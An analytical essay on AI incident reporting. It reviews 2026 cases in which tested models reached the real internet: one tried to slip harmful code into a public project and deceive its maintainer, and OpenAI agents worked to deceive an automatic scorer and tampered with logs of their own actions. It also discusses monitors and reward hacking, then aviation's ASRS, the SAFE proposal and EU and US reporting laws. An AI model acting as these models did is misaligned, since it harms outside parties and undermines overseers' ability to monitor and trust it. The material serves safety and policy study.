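A contractor can more easily spot an error that affects several developers, because each developer normally sees only its own runs. But it has a strong commercial reason to keep quiet, since the developers are its customers. Irregular deserves credit for notifying OpenAI promptly. Its public statement, quoted in Piracy Monitor's *AI agents caught engaging in impersonation, social engineering, embedding malicious code*, was much less informative. It described "a few interactions" in which internet access was "unintentionally made available" and said the underlying issues had been fixed. Irregular was also preparing a white paper on running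 such tests safely, which could be more useful to other testers if it explains how the misunderstanding arose.

### The UK institute's own report

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), by contrast, had opened the internet connection on purpose, because it wanted its tests to resemble what a capable human attacker could do and the models needed to download tools. It ran one hacking exercise 122 times, with seven models and two simulated networks. In 10 of those runs, models took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people or organisations.

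The activity began on 25 July. On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving a test machine, and within about an hour they had stopped every run and isolated the machines. AISI told GitHub, where much of the activity took place, before publishing its *Incident Report* on 4 August. It told OpenAI on 3 August, six days after finding the problem, which seems slow given that another OpenAI customer might have been running a similar test.

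Claude Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's most capable models, took 17 of the 19 actions. AISI ran the model 43 times, and the actions occurred in nine of those runs, or about one in five. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two actions, both in one of its 35 runs. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get harmful code into a public software project and to deceive the person responsible for approving the code, who refused.

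AISI said it had found no resulting real-world harm. If that is right, the event was a near miss, and a fairly narrow one, because people rather than technical barriers stopped several of the attempts. A member of the public was also suspicious of the code and opened it in a safe environment. These outsiders noticed something, but they had no way to know that the code came from a government test or that AISI would have wanted to hear about it.

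AISI acknowledged that it had contributed to the incident. It had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and had not reconsidered quickly enough as models improved. It named some systems as out of bounds in the prompt but did not explain what the models could do on the internet. Some prompts were also misconfigured, so the intended solution appeared not to exist. AISI thinks near-impossible tasks may make models more likely to break rules, but some models broke them even with the correct instructions.

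In response, AISI tightened its controls on internet access, introduced live monitoring, and added checks that each task has a solution. It also began auditing earlier tests. By 23 October, open internet access was no longer standard in its cyber testing, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), which appeared alongside a separate report from AISI.

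| | OpenAI and Hugging Face | Anthropic and Irregular | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activity | Mainly 8–13 July | January, and from April | 25–28 July |
| When the tester noticed | 19–20 July | 23–24 July; January incident in August | 28 July |
| What revealed it | An internal alert, after Hugging Face's announcement | A search of old records, after OpenAI's disclosure | General security monitoring |
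| First public account by the tester | 21 July | 30 July; January incident on 9 September | 4 August |

AISI noticed by far the fastest because somebody was watching the network, even though the monitoring was not designed to watch the test. Reading transcripts afterwards can reveal more about what happened, but by then the model has finished.

### How the diagnosis changed

Anthropic mostly blamed the test set-up for its incidents. On 30 July, it called them "closer to a harness and operational failure" than to a failure of alignment (the harness is the software that runs the test). In its written reasoning, Claude had repeatedly described real systems as parts of the exercise, and Anthropic concluded that Claude believed they were.

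By 31 August, Anthropic had changed its diagnosis to an operational security failure plus two alignment issues. One was motivated reasoning, in which Claude may have interpreted signs of the real internet in whatever way let it continue. The other was a willingness to take harmful actions to complete a narrow task, which Anthropic also calls recklessness.

On 9 September, Anthropic published experiments that supported this second diagnosis. Researchers restarted the models from points within the recorded runs and changed the evidence they saw. In the incident with the harmful software, clearer signs that the internet was real made Mythos 5 more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but hardly changed its actions. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of Mythos 5, which were shown the results of those actions one at a time and without the earlier context, were much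 more likely to recognise that a system was real.

The older Claude Opus 4.7, by contrast, had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. It went ahead much less often when researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

Anthropic's newest model continued its attack in most of the reruns, so it may have been luck that the model stopped in the incident described in the July account. Anthropic had taken some comfort from that incident because the model stopped after identifying the target as real.

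Anthropic now accepts that its July post made claims about Claude's beliefs that were too strong, given that they were based only on what Claude wrote. The criticism is fair, but Anthropic was still right to publish within a week. Other testers needed to know about the open connection, and they could act on that without being sure how the model had reasoned. The post could have said that what Claude believed was uncertain.

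The incidents happened partly because the test environments were online and partly because of how Mythos 5 handles inconvenient evidence. Anthropic believes that none of the incidents would have occurred if the environments had been offline as intended, though this would not have changed how the model handles such evidence. Anthropic thinks a repeat is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is asking Claude to carry out a cyberattack and additional safeguards are running.

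OpenAI's explanation changed too. It first said that its models had broken into Hugging Face to get the answers to a test. METR and Redwood Research, another independent research group, examined about 1,300 transcripts at OpenAI's request. They told Forlini that the models already had a way to produce the answers and were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could deceive it. Their review covered only 7 to 13 July, although the behaviour had begun in May.

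METR's investigation of Anthropic has broader terms. METR can see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's employees may give it confidential information. The initial agreement ran for eight weeks, with an option to extend. METR does not appear to have published its findings yet, so the revised diagnosis still depends on Anthropic's own investigation.

### What Anthropic changed

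The fixes address the test set-up as well as the models. Anthropic paused outside testing of unreleased models until its partners had adopted new practices, which it now follows internally too:

- Tests run without internet access by default, and someone verifies this before every evaluation.
- The tester first has the model look for a way out of the environment, under close supervision and without an internet connection.
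- Someone confirms that the task has a solution.
- The prompt states which systems and actions are in scope.
- A live monitor watches what the model does, ends the run if it goes out of scope, and alerts a person.

The prompt should phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as claims about the environment. The claim "You do not have internet access" was false in Irregular's tests, which gave Claude a reason to doubt what it was seeing. An instruction still applies if someone has misconfigured the machine.

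Anthropic also moved its riskiest internal tests to stronger isolation and searched recent internal evaluations for similar errors. It found various hazards that its ordinary checks had missed. These were misconfigurations that models had used, though none had led to a compromise of outside systems.

The live monitors look promising because they reliably caught the behaviour when Anthropic tried them on the recorded incidents. A different monitor, which reads transcripts afterwards, would probably have missed the Mythos 5 incident. It flagged only about 1% of the model's actions because Mythos 5's written reasoning led it to conclude that the environment was simulated, the same mistake Anthropic made in its first diagnosis. When researchers hid the reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50%.

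### Errors in training

An error in training usually causes no immediate harm. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts automatically scored tasks, called training environments, and training adjusts its behaviour to earn higher scores. If the scoring has a loophole, the model can learn to exploit it, which researchers call reward hacking. This raises the model's scores without causing a crash.

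Developers sometimes catch training errors early. In February 2026, Anthropic noticed that a model in training, Claude Mythos Preview, was writing notes to "the reviewer" even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. The model had picked up the habit from tasks that did mention one. It was also adding many disclaimers to gain a reward meant for honesty. Anthropic discarded three days of training, changed the training environments and resumed from an earlier version of the model.

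By the spring, Anthropic was producing environments faster than it could vet them. It also found that it had accidentally trained on the model's written reasoning in a fraction of its runs. Anthropic tries to avoid this because it may teach a model to hide its actual reasoning, which investigators rely on.

Anthropic traced the accident to several misconfigurations, and in April it froze all changes to its production training environments for about a month. During the freeze, it flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems ranging from reward hacking to broken tasks. It fixed each flagged environment before returning it to training, and rebuilt its review process.

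The monitors had already detected some flawed environments, but the people checking the alarms had dismissed them as false, so the environments stayed in use longer than they should have. This is an understandable mistake when alarms arrive faster than people can check them, especially if many are false. Anthropic is tightening its rules for dismissing an alarm and trying to make the monitors more precise. Stricter rules alone could just lengthen the queue of alarms waiting to be checked.

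Anthropic's August account gives no figures for how the accident with written reasoning affected its models, and such an effect would be easy to miss. Suppose a developer means to penalise a model for taking shortcuts, but the penalty also falls on what the model writes in its reasoning. The model may stop mentioning its shortcuts but keep taking them. A developer who counted only admitted shortcuts would think the penalty was working well, so a sudden fall in that number should prompt a search for unadmitted ones.

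To find out how much flawed environments matter, Anthropic trained a version of Claude Opus 4.8 on 80 real environments with known loopholes, then tested it in a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face incident. According to Anthropic, this version attacked the simulated Hugging Face in 38% of runs, while eight production models never did. Normal training would contain a much smaller proportion of bad environments, so 38% is closer to a worst case than to a forecast. Still, the result shows that a scoring error in one task can affect a model's behavior in very different tasks.

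### False assurance about Mythos 5

A decision during the training of Mythos 5 shows how test results can wrongly reassure a developer. Anthropic trained two versions, one of them on environments that reward a model for accepting that a task is impossible instead of trying to get around the obstacle. Anthropic was unsure about the quality of these environments and had weak evidence that they made the model lazy. The other version was trained without them and also learned to ask fewer unnecessary questions.

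Anthropic's alignment evaluations showed slightly worse results for the version without the environments, but the difference was within the normal variation between training runs. Employees found that version much more usable, so Anthropic chose it. As with the OpenAI update that made GPT-4o more flattering, people liked the model, and the evidence against it looked weak.

Anthropic now calls the removal a mistake. In a later experiment, it took a copy of Mythos 5 from midway through training and trained it with more environments of this kind. The copy scored about 2.8 on a 10-point scale of biased reasoning, where lower is better, compared with about 4.1 for the finished Mythos 5. This supports Anthropic's conclusion, but the two original versions differed in more than one way, so it is hard to say how much of the difference between them came from removing the environments.

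Anthropic's pre-release tests also gave no warning of how badly Mythos 5 could behave, because none of them combined a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution with mixed signals about whether the environment was real. When Anthropic later built such a test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% and 33% for two newer models. Those rates are probably higher than in ordinary conditions, because the testing software is designed to provoke bad behaviour. But the original tests could not have measured the problem, and a good result on them was easy to mistake for evidence that the problem did not exist.

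### What a report on these errors should record

The reporting forms described earlier mainly suit systems in use. They ask what the system did and whom it harmed, but a test or training error may have no harm to describe, and its cause may be a difference between the planned conditions and the real ones. A useful form would need some additional fields:

| What to record | Why the 2026 cases suggest it |
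|---|---|
| Stated conditions, including the exact prompt | Anthropic's prompt ruled out internet access |
| Actual conditions | The machines were online |
| Who checked the conditions, how and when | Neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew about the connection |
| Affected runs, and how the reporter looked for them | Anthropic's first search missed the January incident |
| Other users of the same environment | Irregular also tested models from OpenAI and Meta |
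| Earlier alarms, and why someone dismissed them | Anthropic's reviewers rejected true alarms about training environments |
| Published results that the error may affect | A faulty set-up can make a score too high or too low |

Asking who checked is particularly important when two organisations share the work, because each can easily assume that the other has tested the connection. The form should therefore ask for the date and result of an actual check, since a contract or design document shows only what people intended. Recording who was responsible need not mean punishing that person.

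Reporters should also separate what they observed from how they interpret it. "Claude wrote that the website was part of the simulation" was an observation, and it remained true when Anthropic changed its diagnosis, whereas the interpretation "Claude believed it" became less well supported. The form should also record whether the model could alter the records. METR and Redwood found that OpenAI's agents had put considerable effort into tampering with the logs of their own actions, so even a log of commands is reliable only if the developer keeps a copy that the model cannot alter.

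These errors can distort published results in either direction. A model may look better at hacking than it is if it obtains answers without solving the exercises. It may look worse if a prompt makes a solvable task look impossible, as some of AISI's did, and a developer might then release it with safeguards that are too weak. Anthropic's July post covers the harm to outsiders in detail but has little on whether the open connection distorted any test scores.

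A report of a training error should likewise identify which models learned from the faulty runs. If a developer has accidentally trained a model on its written reasoning, for example, any published safety test that relies on reading that reasoning should be reviewed. The developer often won't know which models were affected when it files the first report, so the form should accept "unknown" and request an update by a set date. Anthropic already adds dated corrections to its incident reports, including one about how long the harmful software had been available, and it could do the same for test scores.

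## What makes people report their own mistakes?

A report form can include a box for who checked the internet connection, but the only person who knows may be the one who forgot to, and that person has to decide whether admitting it is worth the risk. American aviation has worked on this problem for fifty years, and designers of AI reporting schemes often use its Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) as a model.

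### Why the reports go to NASA

On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport near Washington hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. According to NASA's *ASRS*, the United pilots told their company, which warned its other pilots, but nobody had a way to warn the pilots of other airlines.

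The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation and punishes pilots who break its rules, started a voluntary reporting programme in 1975. The programme failed amid distrust of the agency. *The Aviation Safety Reporting System* (Eisenbraun, 1980) traces this distrust partly to an earlier FAA study of near collisions, whose participants believed that the agency had manipulated or omitted their data. According to the pilots' association AOPA, the airline pilots' union told the FAA that someone other than the agency had to receive the reports.

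The FAA therefore asked NASA to run the system, which opened in April 1976. NASA does aviation research as well as space exploration, and it has no power to punish pilots. Aviation organisations agreed to recommend the system to their members after further changes, including removing airlines' names from the database.

### What happens to a report

NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* describes the process:

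1. A pilot, controller, mechanic or anyone else describes an event on a paper or online form. A strip at the top carries the reporter's name and contact details.
2. Two analysts read the report within five working days. If it describes an urgent hazard, they can send an alert, without names, to an organisation able to fix it.
3. The analysts combine reports of the same event and choose some for fuller study. They may phone the reporter to clear up details.
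4. They remove everything that could identify the people involved and return the strip to the reporter, stamped with the date.
5. The finished record goes into a public database, and NASA destroys the original report.

Analysts can phone reporters because a report is confidential when it arrives and becomes anonymous only later. This gives them a few days to ask questions, which they could not do if reports were anonymous from the start. Around 1979, analysts wanted to call back about 16% of reporters and reached roughly 70% of those.

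The analysts are mostly pilots, controllers and mechanics, many of them retired. NASA does not let them work for the FAA or an airline while they are analysts.

ASRS received about 400 reports a month at first. It now usually receives more than 10,000 a month and has received more than 2.3 million in total, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026). In February 2026, a quieter month, it received 8,846 reports, of which 4,695 came from airline and air taxi pilots and only 266 from controllers. NASA issued 36 alerts that month.

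NASA cannot order anyone to act on an alert, but people often do. In *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)*, Hooey (2021) gives examples from her time as the system's director. One pilot reported that an arrival chart gave an altitude of 2,000 feet instead of 3,000, and the publisher corrected it. Another reported that an aircraft's wings had oscillated in light turbulence, and the FAA looked for similar incidents and found about 40.

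NASA also publishes excerpts from the reports in a monthly newsletter, which typically gets over 1.5 million reads a year. The newsletter teaches other pilots, and it also shows the people who filed reports that somebody read them. NASA considers this feedback far more important than efficient data collection.

### What the reporter gets in return

In CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*, Gabriel Accascina, a former United Nations official and licensed commercial pilot, describes filing a report after a flight over California. Another radio call had cut across the controller's instruction to remain clear of some restricted airspace. Accascina heard a clearance to enter and clipped a corner of it. Nothing came of it, but the same mix-up could have ended badly on a busier day.

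A pilot in this position gets two kinds of protection. The FAA may not use the report, or anything derived from it, to take action against the pilot. The FAA might still learn about the violation in another way, for example from a controller. It can then put the violation on record, but under FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) it imposes no fine and does not suspend the pilot's certificate, provided that:

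- the violation was inadvertent;
- it did not involve a crime or an accident, or reveal that the pilot lacked the necessary competence;
- the FAA has not found the pilot in violation in an enforcement action during the previous five years;
- the pilot can prove that they sent NASA a report within 10 days of the violation, or of when they learned or should have learned of it.

The returned strip provides this proof, and pilots must keep it safe because NASA has no copy. They can file as many reports as they like, but there is a limit on how often they can use the protection from penalties (AIN, *NASA clarifies its Aviation Safety Reporting System*, 2007).

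Reports of crimes and accidents are not confidential either. NASA passes reports of crimes to the Justice Department and reports of accidents to the National Transportation Safety Board. It copies both to the FAA and leaves the names on them. Filing with NASA also does not replace any other report that the rules require. ASRS is therefore a system for honest errors that did not lead to an accident.

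Originally, one timely report protected everyone involved in the event. In 1979 the head of the FAA, Langhorne Bond, tried to abolish this "blanket immunity", which the agency believed was hindering enforcement. Aviation groups objected immediately, and Bond settled for a compromise. The waiver now covers only people who can prove that they filed, which probably encourages each crew member to file a separate report.

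It is hard to tell how much of the system's success comes from this protection and how much from NASA's independence. Aviation groups at the time attributed much of the success to the immunity, but they had an interest in keeping it.

### What ten thousand reports a month cannot show

NASA warns that voluntary reports are not a representative sample of the events they describe, although people sometimes treat them as one. NASA does not verify the reports either, according to its *ASRS Database Online*. The FAA advises against using the data to determine trends, because some groups know more about the reporting system or have stronger reasons to file. Comparison with flight recorder data shows that even experienced pilots often misjudge how far their aircraft dropped in turbulence.

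Reports fell from 107,879 in 2019 to 65,656 in 2020 because the pandemic had grounded much of the fleet. The cause of a decline is less clear in AIN's *ACSF ASAP reports dip altitude deviation still tops* (2025), which covers a voluntary programme that the Air Charter Safety Foundation runs for employees. Regulatory violations reported to the programme fell from six in January to none in June. The foundation suggested that safety might have improved or that employees might have reported less.

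The same caution applies to AI, where a laboratory whose staff file 500 reports a year could easily be safer than one whose staff file five. Charles Billings, who helped design ASRS, thought the value of the reports lay in studying the narratives carefully, not in counting events.

### Nine industries compared

Kevin Wei and Lennart Heim examined how nine American industries collect reports in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*. The industries are aviation, nuclear power, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. Their seven dimensions describe the choices that a designer has to make, and the last column applies them to ASRS:

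| Dimension | Options | ASRS |
|---|---|---|
| Policy goal | Learning or accountability | Learning |
| Who submits and who receives | Users, victims, employees, companies, other third parties, governments | Mostly pilots and aviation workers, to NASA |
| Type of incident | Safety, security or rights | Safety |
| How far the risk has developed | Hazard, situation (a hazard exposed to the outside world), near miss, harm | Anything short of an accident |
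| Enforcement | Voluntary or mandatory | Voluntary |
| Anonymity | Open, confidential or anonymous | Confidential, then anonymous |
| What happens afterwards | Sharing, public disclosure, audit, regulatory action | Sharing and public disclosure |

Wei and Heim found few systems that pursue both learning and accountability, because people won't volunteer their mistakes to an agency that may fine them. They suggest building separate systems for the two goals.

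**Mandatory reporting** usually covers severe harm and goes to a regulator, and it can change behaviour. In one study, compulsory reporting of data breaches to state attorneys general reduced complaints of identity theft by about 10%, possibly because companies became more careful. However, companies exploit any vagueness about what they have to report. Some states exempted breaches of encrypted data, so companies there did not report breaches even when the thieves had also taken the encryption key. When the road safety regulator's requirements for documents about defects were unclear, car manufacturers denied that the problems were safety-related. One of them later recalled its cars over the same problems.

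A threshold can also be so low that trivial reports overwhelm the regulator. For severe AI incidents, Wei and Heim think a phased duty may work, in which the company files a quick first notice that it can amend as it investigates.

**Voluntary channels** can collect the rest, especially near misses. In one hospital study, 82% of the reported safety incidents harmed nobody. A duty to report only serious harm would have missed nearly all of these. Wei and Heim find general agreement that nobody should be punished for reporting their own near miss.

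**Who should run the system** depends on its goal. Regulators usually receive mandatory reports because they can act on them, but people who report voluntarily tend to trust an agency without that power. Regulators may also prefer not to hear bad news that reflects on them. For example, after the FAA replaced most of its striking air traffic controllers in 1981, it cited falling numbers of near collisions as evidence that flying was still safe. Moore (1987), in *Aviation Safety*, describes how a consumer group obtained the raw reports and found many missing from the FAA's database. The agency then raised its 1984 figure from 299 to 589 and admitted that near collisions had been rising since the strike.

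Having several reporting channels also helps, because different people see different problems. The FAA's records cover an estimated 91% of wildlife collisions with commercial aircraft. Most of these reports come from one central system, but at least ten others contribute. Consumers with a faulty product mostly tell the shop or service provider (81% in a European poll) and seldom tell a government agency (10%). An AI company that gives its users no way to report harm will therefore miss information that is unlikely to reach anyone else.

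ASRS has been hard to copy. NASA runs the Confidential Close Call Reporting System for American railways and lists it among the systems that ASRS inspired. Wei and Heim count it as a failure because only 23 of about 800 railway companies took part and some of those withdrew. NASA was the independent recipient in both industries, so a trusted recipient is evidently not enough. One difference is that a pilot can mail a form to NASA without asking anybody, whereas the railway scheme needed companies to join.

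Wei and Heim doubt that the aviation model would transfer easily to AI. Developers compete fiercely and guard technical details, the harms are spread over many industries, and there are almost no unions to help run a reporting scheme. Aviation's close cooperation between regulator and industry could also turn into regulatory capture, in which the regulator serves the companies it oversees. An AI engineer also has no licence for a regulator to suspend, and is more likely to fear their employer, which in turn fears a lawsuit.

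### The problem of liability

An injured person has to show harm to win damages, and an incident report describes harm. McGregor argues that this is why companies, which know the most about AI failures, are so reluctant to write them down. Opposing lawyers can demand the records in discovery, the stage of an American lawsuit when each side must hand over relevant documents. A lawyer at an AI company would notice that in March 2026 a jury found Meta and Google liable in a case about social media addiction, while about two thousand similar lawsuits were pending.

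McGregor advises companies to collect incidents internally and have their lawyers turn them into engineering requirements, in a form that does not add to the company's liability. This would be better than collecting nothing, but competitors would not hear about the incidents. Even inside the company, an engineer told only that agents now need a second approval before deleting a database would not learn how the last database was lost, and would find it hard to spot a related problem.

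Reporting a near miss carries less legal risk than reporting an accident, because nobody can sue for harm that didn't happen. ASRS benefits from this because it excludes accidents. Some risk remains, though. Suppose a company records that its agent nearly deleted a customer's files but does nothing about it, and a month later the agent deletes another customer's files. The first report would then be strong evidence that the company knew about the problem.

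American law offers hospitals stronger protection. Under the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005, a hospital can send its reports and analyses of errors to a patient safety organisation, a federally approved outside body. The documents are then privileged, so with narrow exceptions a patient who sues cannot obtain them or use them in court. The privilege does not cover medical records and other original documents, which patients can still use to prove what happened.

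In a survey that Wei and Heim cite, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if the reports were safe from discovery. The physicians were only predicting their own behavior, and hospital staff still leave many incidents unreported.

A similar privilege for AI would protect a company's analysis but leave its logs, prompts and permission settings available to the courts. It would need a rule about keeping those records, because otherwise a company that deletes logs after 30 days could have a protected analysis and leave no evidence for anyone else. Even with the logs, injured people might lose more from the privilege than patients do, because many independent doctors can read a medical chart but few outsiders could have worked out Anthropic's compiler bug from raw records. The privilege seems easiest to justify for near misses and for reports that a company shares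 with its competitors, where the public gets the most in return.

### Should governments start with security?

McGregor recommends that governments start with security incidents and clearly label the data as such. Governments have coordinated lists of software vulnerabilities for decades, and most people accept that this serves both companies and the public. Collecting data about harm is much harder politically because it can make powerful companies liable. Once a government has built some capacity, it could also collect data on safety failures. McGregor sees H.R. 9333, a bill introduced in Congress in June 2026, as a possible route.

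His argument is about what is politically achievable, and he may well be right about compulsory reporting in the United States. But there is a good case for including safety failures from the beginning. Wei and Heim point out that safety reporting came first and security reporting borrowed from it. Safety information is also less dangerous to share than security information. And people often don't know whether there was an attacker when they have to choose a form, as Hugging Face discovered in July.

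A system that covered only security would also leave out much of what goes wrong. The update that made ChatGPT flatter its users and the three bugs that degraded Claude's answers were not security incidents. If the early years of government data contain no such failures, officials may think they are rare. A voluntary safety channel outside the regulator would avoid some of the political difficulty because it would not force companies to hand over evidence against themselves.

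### The Shared AI Findings Exchange

The most concrete attempt to copy ASRS for AI came from industry. On 4 August 2026, members of the Open Secure AI Alliance published a draft for a Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) lists Cisco, CrowdStrike, Nvidia, Red Hat and Hugging Face among the drafters. OpenAI's runaway test had affected Hugging Face a few weeks earlier.

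Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* sets out what members would have to report. An incident counts if an AI system gets into someone else's system without authorisation, breaches confidential information, or keeps probing a live target after its operator suspects that the activity is unauthorised. Certain near misses count too. Members would have to preserve evidence such as prompts, tool calls, permissions and records of what the agent did. They would then follow a timetable:

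- notify affected organisations as soon as possible;
- send SAFE a confidential first report within four business days;
- publish a preliminary factual report within 30 days, "when appropriate";
- provide an update on the repairs within 90 days.

SAFE would look for failures that recur across companies and recommend safeguards. It could also publish reusable tests and settings. Membership would be open to developers, companies that deploy AI, cloud and tool providers, independent researchers and operators of critical infrastructure, among others. Governments could take part as "non-controlling observers". In August the proposal was still a draft open for public comment.

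The draft's rule that "intent does not determine whether an event is reportable" is particularly good for honest errors. A company that believed its test environment was a simulation would still have to report what happened. The rule would have covered the incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute without anyone having to settle what the models believed. The deadlines also look realistic, given how quickly Anthropic published in July, but they would not have helped in the months before the company found its incidents.

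The comparison with aviation is weaker. The Linux Foundation describes ASRS as a system for responding to "flight accidents", but ASRS excludes accidents. Justin Boitano of Nvidia compared the software that runs an agent and records what it does to an aircraft's flight recorder. But flight recorders are used in accident investigations, which the National Transportation Safety Board conducts, and ASRS does not check its reports against them. SAFE would combine the two roles, with companies both volunteering their failures and preserving the evidence for investigators. That could produce better findings than ASRS gets, but it would require much more of the people reporting.

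They would also get less in return, because SAFE has no safe harbour (a legal guarantee that a company will not be penalised for what it discloses). The alliance is relying on the habit of sharing information that already exists in cybersecurity, and Nvidia's Julien Soriano told Axios that there had been "very little pushback". This is encouraging, but agreeing with a draft is easier than reporting something embarrassing that nobody else has noticed, and members have yet to show that they will do that.

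Accascina supports the idea but objects that SAFE has no central public institution equivalent to NASA, and that participating organisations would shape the definitions and categories. The proposal does call for independent governance and for rules that prevent any single company or part of the industry from controlling the findings. Accascina proposes that bodies such as the OECD help write the categories and distribute the lessons without seeing confidential reports, but does not want governments to take over SAFE. These bodies should become involved before the pilot ends, because categories are difficult to change once people have built systems around them.

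A second objection is that, under the draft, members might keep some findings to themselves for safety reasons, and a company could easily mistake a threat to its reputation for a threat to public safety. Accascina would make lessons public by default, with narrow, time-limited exceptions that the company involved does not decide alone. ASRS works much like this, since anyone can search its database.

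Justin Philip Flores, a reader of Accascina's article, raised perhaps the hardest problem. Air traffic controllers can see an aircraft stray whether or not the pilot reports it, but nobody outside an AI company has a comparable view. Pilots also have a reason to file, but lawmakers would find it hard to offer AI companies immunity after a summer in which agents escaped. Accascina called this a very good point and replied that SAFE would at least provide a common system of record, which doesn't exist now.

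That reply is a bit weak, but SAFE's broad membership supports a better one. Victims sometimes notice a failure first, as Hugging Face did. If victims and cloud providers also file reports, SAFE could sometimes match those reports with the developer's, or notice that the developer had sent none. This would work only for failures that affect another company's systems.

Those are mostly the failures that SAFE is meant to cover. Going by Axios' description, a company would probably have nothing to report if its own agent deleted its files using access it had been given, so the lost Swedish television season would fall outside the scheme. A chatbot that gives bad medical advice would fall outside it too. SAFE follows McGregor's advice to begin with security and has the same gap.

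### Keeping sharing apart from reporting

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, runs a private channel where members exchange information. Its slides for a NIST workshop, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), distinguish this sharing from incident reporting. Sharing is continuous, goes in several directions and aims to prevent incidents. Reporting is a formal notice to an authority after an incident, with a deadline. The Forum takes no part in mandatory reporting and warns governments not to design sharing schemes that accidentally trigger a duty to report.

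This is close to the arrangement between NASA and the FAA, and there is a good reason for it. If any candid message to a competitor could trigger a regulator's reporting deadline, companies would send fewer messages and be much less candid in them. But in aviation, using the private channel does not excuse anyone from mandatory reporting. AI companies could reasonably ask for the same separation, as long as mentioning a serious incident privately first does not remove a legal duty to report it.

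The Forum also warns against deadlines that leave no time for thorough analysis. SAFE's four-day limit avoids this problem because it applies only to a first notice.

The Forum's channel covers exploitable flaws, threats to AI models, and dangerous capabilities such as help with biological weapons. Its examples include jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards), data poisoning and cyber threats. If a developer accidentally trained a model on the model's own written reasoning and wanted to warn competitors about the misconfiguration, the warning would not clearly fit any of these categories.

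## Which failures must be reported by law?

Companies can legally withhold reports from voluntary schemes, so several governments have made some reports compulsory. According to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, only China and the EU had such mandates for general-purpose AI in July 2025. California, New York and Illinois have since enacted their own.

The European and American laws can cover honest errors, because the duty to report doesn't depend on anyone having meant harm. Few errors qualify in practice, since most of the reporting requirements apply only after a death, an injury or very large damage, and a deleted database or a test that reached the internet usually causes none of these.

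| Law | What triggers a report | Who reports, and to whom | Deadline | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 (postponed) | A high-risk system leads to a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | The developer, to a national market surveillance authority | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | Set by member states |
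| EU AI Act, Article 55, with the Code of Practice | The same harms or, in the Commission's view, a serious cybersecurity breach, involving one of the most capable general-purpose models | The developer, to the EU's AI Office | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California, SB 53 | A "critical safety incident" | The developer, to the Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours, to law enforcement or a public safety agency, if people are in imminent danger | Up to $1 million per violation |
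| New York, RAISE Act as amended | The same as in California | The developer, to an office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for repeat violations |

Illinois followed in mid-2026 with SB 315, which defines a critical safety incident exactly as California and New York do. The state's emergency management agency administers the law in consultation with the attorney general, according to the accounting firm KPMG.

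### High-risk systems in Europe

Article 73 applies to AI systems that the EU treats as high-risk, such as hiring tools. The developer must report once it has established that its system caused, or is reasonably likely to have caused, a serious incident. It can send an incomplete report and finish it later, as the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) explains. The developer must then investigate, assess the risk and correct the problem, without altering the system in a way that would interfere with a later inquiry into the causes.

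Because this duty covers breaches of fundamental rights, it can apply even when nobody was injured and nobody intended harm. For example, if a hiring tool marks down women's applications because of a flaw in its training data, and this breaches EU law against discrimination, the tool's developer would probably have to report it. Near misses don't have to be reported, because the system must have led to the harm.

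DLA Piper (2025), another law firm, notes that many terms in the act's definition of a reportable incident are vague or undefined, and that industry has complained about this. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) was supposed to clarify them. The Commission took comments on it until 7 November 2025 but does not appear to have published a final version.

Companies need the guidance less for now. The duty was due to apply from August 2026, but in July the EU postponed its rules for high-risk systems, so Article 73 covers almost nothing yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) explains that technical standards were late and national authorities were not ready, so complying had become harder than expected. The new dates are December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and August 2028 for AI built into products with their own safety rules.

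### The most capable models in Europe

Article 55 is already in force. It requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning roughly the most capable ones, to track and document serious incidents and report them to the AI Office.

The weak point in the EU AI Act's reporting rules is the definition of a serious incident. Legislators wrote it for AI systems with a specific purpose and did not adapt it when they added rules for general-purpose models after ChatGPT appeared. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, from the legal research institute LawAI, argues that "property" in this definition seems to mean physical objects. On that reading, a model could break into a company's servers and copy its data without triggering the duty to report.

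The Commission has tried to close this gap in its guidelines, which also count serious cybersecurity breaches related to a model. So does the Code of Practice, a voluntary document that developers can sign to show that they comply with the act. OpenAI has signed it. Under its Commitment 9, companies have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment.

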